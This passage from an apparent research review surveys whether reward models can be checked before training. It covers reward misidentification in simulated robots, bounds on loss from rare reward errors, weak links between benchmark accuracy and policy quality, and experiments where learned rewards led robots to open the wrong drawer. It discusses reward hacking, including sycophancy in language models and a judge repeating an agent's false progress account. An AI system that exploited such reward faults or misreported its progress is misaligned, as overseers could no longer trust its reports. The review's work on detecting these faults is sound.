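Some models write out their reasoning before they give a score, which gives an auditor something to read but may not make the score more accurate. Liang, Lin and colleagues found that models which first name the current stage of the task still reported that progress was falling in about a third of the cases where the task was advancing. A judge's reasoning can also repeat the agent's false account, as it did with the cereal.

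None of these studies uses saliency maps, activation patching or sparse autoencoders in its main experiments. Many of the robot models have public weights, so researchers could try all three. A saliency map might show whether a model responds to the destination named in the instruction, and patching could test whether its score depends on the destination or only on the frame's position in the video.

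## Do checks made before training predict what the policy will learn?

Static tests, distances and explanations usually examine a reward on behaviour recorded before training, but the trained policy may behave quite differently. Researchers therefore disagree about whether these checks can predict what the policy will learn. If they can't, engineers have to train a policy on every reward they want to evaluate. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that this approach has a weakness, because human approval is used both to train the reward and to judge the policy, so the same human mistakes can affect both.

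### Accurate rewards that produced bad policies

Tien and colleagues showed that a good test score can be badly misleading. Besides the Reacher arm described in the first section, they studied simulated robots that feed a patient with a spoon or scratch an itch on a patient's arm. For each task, they learned a reward from 52,326 comparisons generated with the true reward and tested it on 1,770 new ones.

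| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons (%) | Success after training on the learned reward (%) | Success after training on the true reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6 | 10 | 83 |
| Feeding | 97.6 | 60 | 99 |
| Scratching | 92.8 | 1 | 97 |

In the feeding and scratching tasks, as in Reacher, the learned reward scored the failed policy above the competent one, so the training algorithm was not at fault. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, meaning that the reward has a low test error but produces a bad policy when optimised. But in a running task, the policy did poorly even though the learned reward scored the competent policy higher, which suggested that the training algorithm was at fault.

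Saliency maps helped explain the failures. The Reacher reward rose slightly with the speed of the arm's joints, because speed and true reward were weakly correlated in the data. The trained policy spun the arm much faster than anything in the data, so this small error came to dominate the score. In the feeding data, the spoon almost always approached from the front. The learned reward gave higher scores for a lower signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth, instead of a shorter distance. The score therefore kept rising as the spoon passed the patient's face and moved behind the head. The scratching reward had a similar error and also rewarded turning two of the arm's joints, so the robot waved the end of its arm in circles.

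The researchers drew these maps from rollouts of the failed policies, so the maps are not evidence that an auditor would have found the faults earlier. But someone who thought to place the spoon behind the head could have exposed the feeding fault without training anything.

Tien and colleagues also measured the EPIC distance to the true reward, once on the data used to learn the reward and once on the states that the trained policy visited. On the learning data, a large reward network was closer to the true reward than a small one, with a distance of 0.210 compared with 0.233. On the policy's states, the large network was farther away, at 0.707 compared with 0.598. Noisy labels in the feeding task caused a similar reversal. When the researchers hid part of the relevant information from the reward model, though, the distance on the learning data did predict the worse policy. As with the Mirage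 reward, the distance depended on the states used to measure it, and engineers don't know before training which states the policy will visit.

Better data can prevent some of these errors. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built gridworlds in which an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stops. Successful rollouts end with the agent standing still at the goal, so a reward model can learn to reward calm water even away from the goal. They chose rollouts whose ranking would most reduce the model's uncertainty, then sorted them into one complete ranking. In a version with lava, this method raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7. It had the highest average in five of six tasks, but each task had only five runs, so the statistical evidence is modest.

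### Why a small error can lead to a large loss

Fluri and colleagues' theorem, introduced in the first section, shows that low error on the data does not guarantee low regret. The average error weights each case by how often it appears in the data, but training the policy changes how often cases occur. Behaviour too rare in the data to affect the average error can therefore become common in the trained policy.

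Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove a related bound that shows what else matters besides the error:

loss ≤ (β / 2) × C × V

Here β is the optimisation pressure and V is the variance of the reward's error on the test distribution. C, the coverage factor, is the largest ratio of an output's probability after training to its probability in the test distribution, across policies trained on the learned reward, the true reward or any mixture of the two. The loss is measured in true reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The bound assumes that training finds the best policy under that penalty, and that the test distribution includes every output the original model can produce.

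Suppose a language model gives a bad answer once in 1,000 attempts. The true reward is 0 for a good answer and −1 for a bad one, but the learned reward is 0 for a good answer and +1 for a bad one. The average squared error is only 0.001 × 2² = 0.004. Optimisation multiplies the odds of a bad answer by exp(β), so 13 percent of answers are bad at β = 5 and 96 percent at β = 10. At β = 10, C is about 957, so the bound is 5 × 957 × 0.004 = 19. The bound is loose, since the actual loss is about 1.6, but it correctly shows that an error of 0.004 offers no assurance here.

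Gaps in the training data can also make the policy perform much worse. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives an example in which people compare one pair of actions only once. If that answer is wrong, the best-fitting reward leads the policy to choose a worse action. A pessimistic method, which lowers its reward estimates where the data are sparse, avoids the problem.

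Dandapanthula and colleagues instead collect expert labels on outputs that optimisation might favour. Their method, envelope sampling, draws outputs from a model already optimised against the faulty reward and gives extra weight to the rarer ones. In experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, correcting the reward with these labels reduced reward hacking, while using labels on the original model's outputs did not. This supports the case for trial policies, because the most useful test cases came from a model that had already been optimised. The method's guarantee assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the faulty one, which engineers usually cannot verify.

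Rare errors are not always dangerous, however. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified policy that errors on sufficiently rare outputs hardly affect training of a given length. This is compatible with the result from Dandapanthula and colleagues because they analyse the policy that fully optimises the penalised reward, while Shang and colleagues analyse the path towards it. The outputs must be exponentially rarer as training gets longer, so an engineer who wants to ignore a rare fault has to know how long the policy will train.

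### How well benchmark accuracy predicts results

These theorems show that an accurate reward can fail, but not how often it does. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on comparisons with different shares of the labels reversed at random. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as learned rewards, which gave 90 pairs. The rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and true performance after optimisation was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Rewards with similar accuracy still led to quite different policies. Prediction may be harder in practice than in this experiment, because real reward models often have systematic faults, such as a preference for long answers, instead of random ones.

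Accuracy predicted the results of reinforcement learning best when the test compared very good answers with middling ones. For best-of-n, it was a better predictor when the test compared middling answers with poor ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning pushes the policy further than best-of-n does, so it depends more on how accurately the reward scores very good answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy can mislead if the test answers differ from those the policy writes. But when Wen and colleagues tested rewards on answers from the same model they were optimising, the correlations between accuracy and results did not consistently improve.

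Results for reinforcement learning are less encouraging in studies of separately developed reward models. Malik and colleagues found, across 113 reward models, that RewardBench 2 scores strongly predicted best-of-n results. For reinforcement learning, it also mattered whether the policy and the reward model came from the same family of language models. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models on 13 reward models each, using another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in this stand-in reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with reinforcement learning for its own benchmark, and at most 0.14 for two other benchmarks.

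*R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models with similar scores on three benchmarks. The policies trained with them both earned steadily more learned reward, but one kept improving on independent tests while the other collapsed. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a reward model with a higher RewardBench score did not always produce a better policy. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model led to longer and longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model.

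Shang and colleagues argue that accuracy predicts poorly because it counts every wrong ranking equally. Training mainly raises the probability of answers that score above the policy's current average. If that average is 0.5, wrongly scoring a bad answer 0.3 and a better one 0.2 usually does little harm, because neither answer will become more common. Some errors even help. A policy that often gives mediocre answers can get stuck on them under the true reward, so a reward that scores them too low may lead it to the best answer sooner. They devised a version of accuracy that doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if the worse answer scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted results better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4.

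### When success and failure rise together

A success rate that rises during training can also falsely reassure engineers. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They counted a wrong-object failure when the robot failed at the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 2 centimetres further out. The initial policy succeeded in 17.2 percent of attempts and made this mistake in 14.1 percent. The table shows how these rates changed after training on four rewards, including Robometer and RoboReward from the previous section.

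| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success score | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published training method | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's measure of how far the drawer opened | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The last increase is within the margin of error. The task, the initial policy and the training algorithm were the same, so the learned rewards must have caused the extra mistakes. All five training runs with Robometer's success score showed the same effect.

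Before training, Robometer had seemed accurate. A common measure of accuracy, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Robometer's AUROC on the initial policy's rollouts was 0.850, where guessing gives 0.5. But this figure is a weighted average over the two kinds of failure:

overall AUROC = λ × (AUROC against wrong-object failures) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC against other failures)

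where λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. The initial policy failed 424 times, 72 of them with the wrong drawer, so λ = 0.17. The overall figure is 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850. Robometer easily recognised the many attempts in which the robot achieved little, but it was barely better than guessing at telling the right drawer from the wrong one.

Luo and colleagues found the reason by changing the instruction. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to rollouts that opened the middle one. When it was to pick up a cup, all the scores fell to nearly zero. The scores depended on the kind of task in the instruction but not on which drawer it named. An auditor can run this test before training.

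### Which behaviours grow

Luo and colleagues explain the result with the same mathematical model of training that Dandapanthula and colleagues use. In this model, training multiplies the probability of each rollout by exp(score / temperature), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The temperature is 1/β, so a lower temperature means stronger optimisation. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than that of the rollouts it can replace. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other rollout.

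Here is an example with invented scores and a temperature of 0.5. For simplicity, all rollouts with the same outcome have the same score.

| Outcome | Share before | Score | exp(score / 0.5) | Share before × exp | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.60 | 3.32 | 0.56 | 31% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.55 | 3.00 | 0.42 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.10 | 1.22 | 0.84 | 46% |

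The reward scores success higher than choosing the wrong drawer, but both outcomes become more common, replacing other failures, because both score well above the initial average of 0.25. In the actual warm-start experiment, which began from a different policy, 302 attempts that had been other failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures.

Stronger optimisation can change this result. At a temperature of 0.1, the shares in the example become 65, 33 and 2 percent. The average score is then 0.57, above the wrong drawer's 0.55, so optimising still harder would make that mistake rarer. Real scores vary within each outcome, however, and under strong optimisation the highest-scoring rollouts have the most influence on the policy. Luo and colleagues saw this when they let a policy choose only among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that determined its movements. Robometer gave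 its highest scores to patterns that opened the wrong drawer. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4.

### Predictions made before training

The researchers tested the rule on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a bright red target cube on a wooden block and ignore a decoy cube. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the target. Before training, the researchers made a prediction for each of three arrangements.

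In the first arrangement, the decoy was nearly the same red as the target and stood in the position that Robometer scored higher. Stacks of the decoy scored 0.67 on average and stacks of the target 0.55, so the rule predicted more wrong-object stacks. These rose from 20 to 69 percent. In the second, the researchers swapped the cubes. The target now scored higher, so the rule predicted no increase, and wrong-object stacks fell from 18 percent to zero. In the third, the cubes stood as in the first, but the robot trained with both the near-red decoy and a blue one. The rule again predicted no increase, and wrong-object stacks again fell from 18 percent to zero.

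The rule was right in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues trained the full policy. It predicted an increase in five of them and did not in the other four. They made seven of these predictions before training. This record is impressive, but it is weaker evidence than nine independent successes because each study used one of the same two tasks. Someone who always predicted an increase in the drawer task and never in the stacking task would have been right in seven of the nine studies.

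The restricted policies provide a more detailed test. Across 26 settings, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89. Luo and colleagues set the temperature in these predictions from each run's gain in learned reward, so they did not predict the size of the changes entirely in advance. A simpler measure, how far wrong-object failures score above the average, needs no temperature. Across the drawer settings that used Robometer, its correlation with the change in mistakes was 0.80, compared with only 0.10 for the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures.

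The effect also appeared on a physical robot. The researchers ran policies trained in simulation on a real arm and cabinet, with 120 trials for each condition. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 percent of trials, compared with 24.2 percent after training on Robometer and 10.0 percent after training on the simulator's signal. The 95 percent interval for the difference between the two trained groups runs from about 4 to 25 points, which supports a higher rate after Robometer training but leaves the size of the difference uncertain. Success rose in both groups.

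### Repairing the reward

Luo and colleagues repaired the reward by removing the credit for moving the wrong object. After each simulated rollout, they returned every object not named in the instruction to its original position, re-rendered the video frames and had Robometer score them. A robot that had opened the upper drawer then appeared to have achieved nothing. In the drawer task, the average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27, so the rule predicted no increase in these failures.

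Training confirmed this. Success at the drawer task rose by 14.1 points, and wrong-object failures changed by 1.9 points, about the same as with the simulator's signal. In the first stacking arrangement, success rose from 19 to 82 percent and stacks of the decoy disappeared. On the physical robot, the repaired reward led to wrong-object failures in 10.8 percent of trials. Re-rendering the frames without moving the objects back did not help. A simpler repair, giving no reward if an unnamed object had moved, also failed, because the initial policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes.

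The repair requires a simulator that can restore individual objects, but no human labels. It also assumes that changes to unnamed objects don't matter. If a robot knocked over a glass while opening the drawer, putting the glass back would hide the damage from the reward model.

### What the check requires

To use the rule as a check, engineers run the initial policy, label the outcome of each rollout, score the rollouts with the reward and compare the average score for each outcome. Luo and colleagues used 120 to 512 rollouts per check, while one training run used 5,040. A simulator can often supply the labels, and for a physical robot a person can label the rollouts by watching videos.

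Engineers also have to know which outcomes compete. In the second stacking arrangement, stacks of the decoy averaged 0.52, above the 0.34 average for all rollouts. If the researchers had relied on this comparison, as they did in the drawer task, they would have wrongly predicted an increase in decoy stacks. They avoided this mistake because they had studied how the initial policy chose its cube. Engineers working with an unfamiliar policy may not know which comparison to make.

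As published, the check also requires someone to suspect the failure, because "wrong object" has to be one of the labels. Engineers could loosen this requirement by watching all the failed rollouts that score above average and looking for patterns. That would find a high-scoring mistake nobody had named, if the initial policy already makes it and the viewer recognises it as a failure. A mistake that occurs once in 1,000 attempts has a 60 percent chance of not appearing in 512 rollouts. The check also cannot predict behaviour that first appears during training, such as the spinning in Tien and colleagues' Reacher task if the initial policy never spins.

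The experiments cover a narrow range of conditions. Both tasks involve choosing between similar objects, the initial policies already made the mistake in 14 to 20 percent of attempts, and each policy had learned a single task. The stacking policy had learned from demonstrations in which half the stacks used the decoy. The underlying mathematics is not specific to robots, and Luo and colleagues note that Shapira and colleagues derived the same condition for sycophancy in language models. But a long conversation or a household task can go wrong in many more ways than the drawer task, and each kind of failure may compete with different behaviour.

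### What would settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would compare the checks on the same rewards. One team would receive dozens of reward models for robots and language models, together with the initial policies, and would be told how much training would follow. It would record which behaviours it expected to become more common, and by how much, using static tests, explanations, distances from a trusted reward where one exists, and Luo and colleagues' rule. A second team would then train several policies on each reward and measure the outcomes without using that reward.

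The first team should not know which failures the second will count, and some of those failures should be absent from the initial rollouts. Each check should also be compared with a short trial run that uses the same resources. If the checks predicted new and unnamed failures better than the trial runs did, engineers would have good reason to evaluate rewards without training. If they predicted only failures that were already visible, engineers could use them to reject bad rewards early but would still need trial policies to look for the rest.
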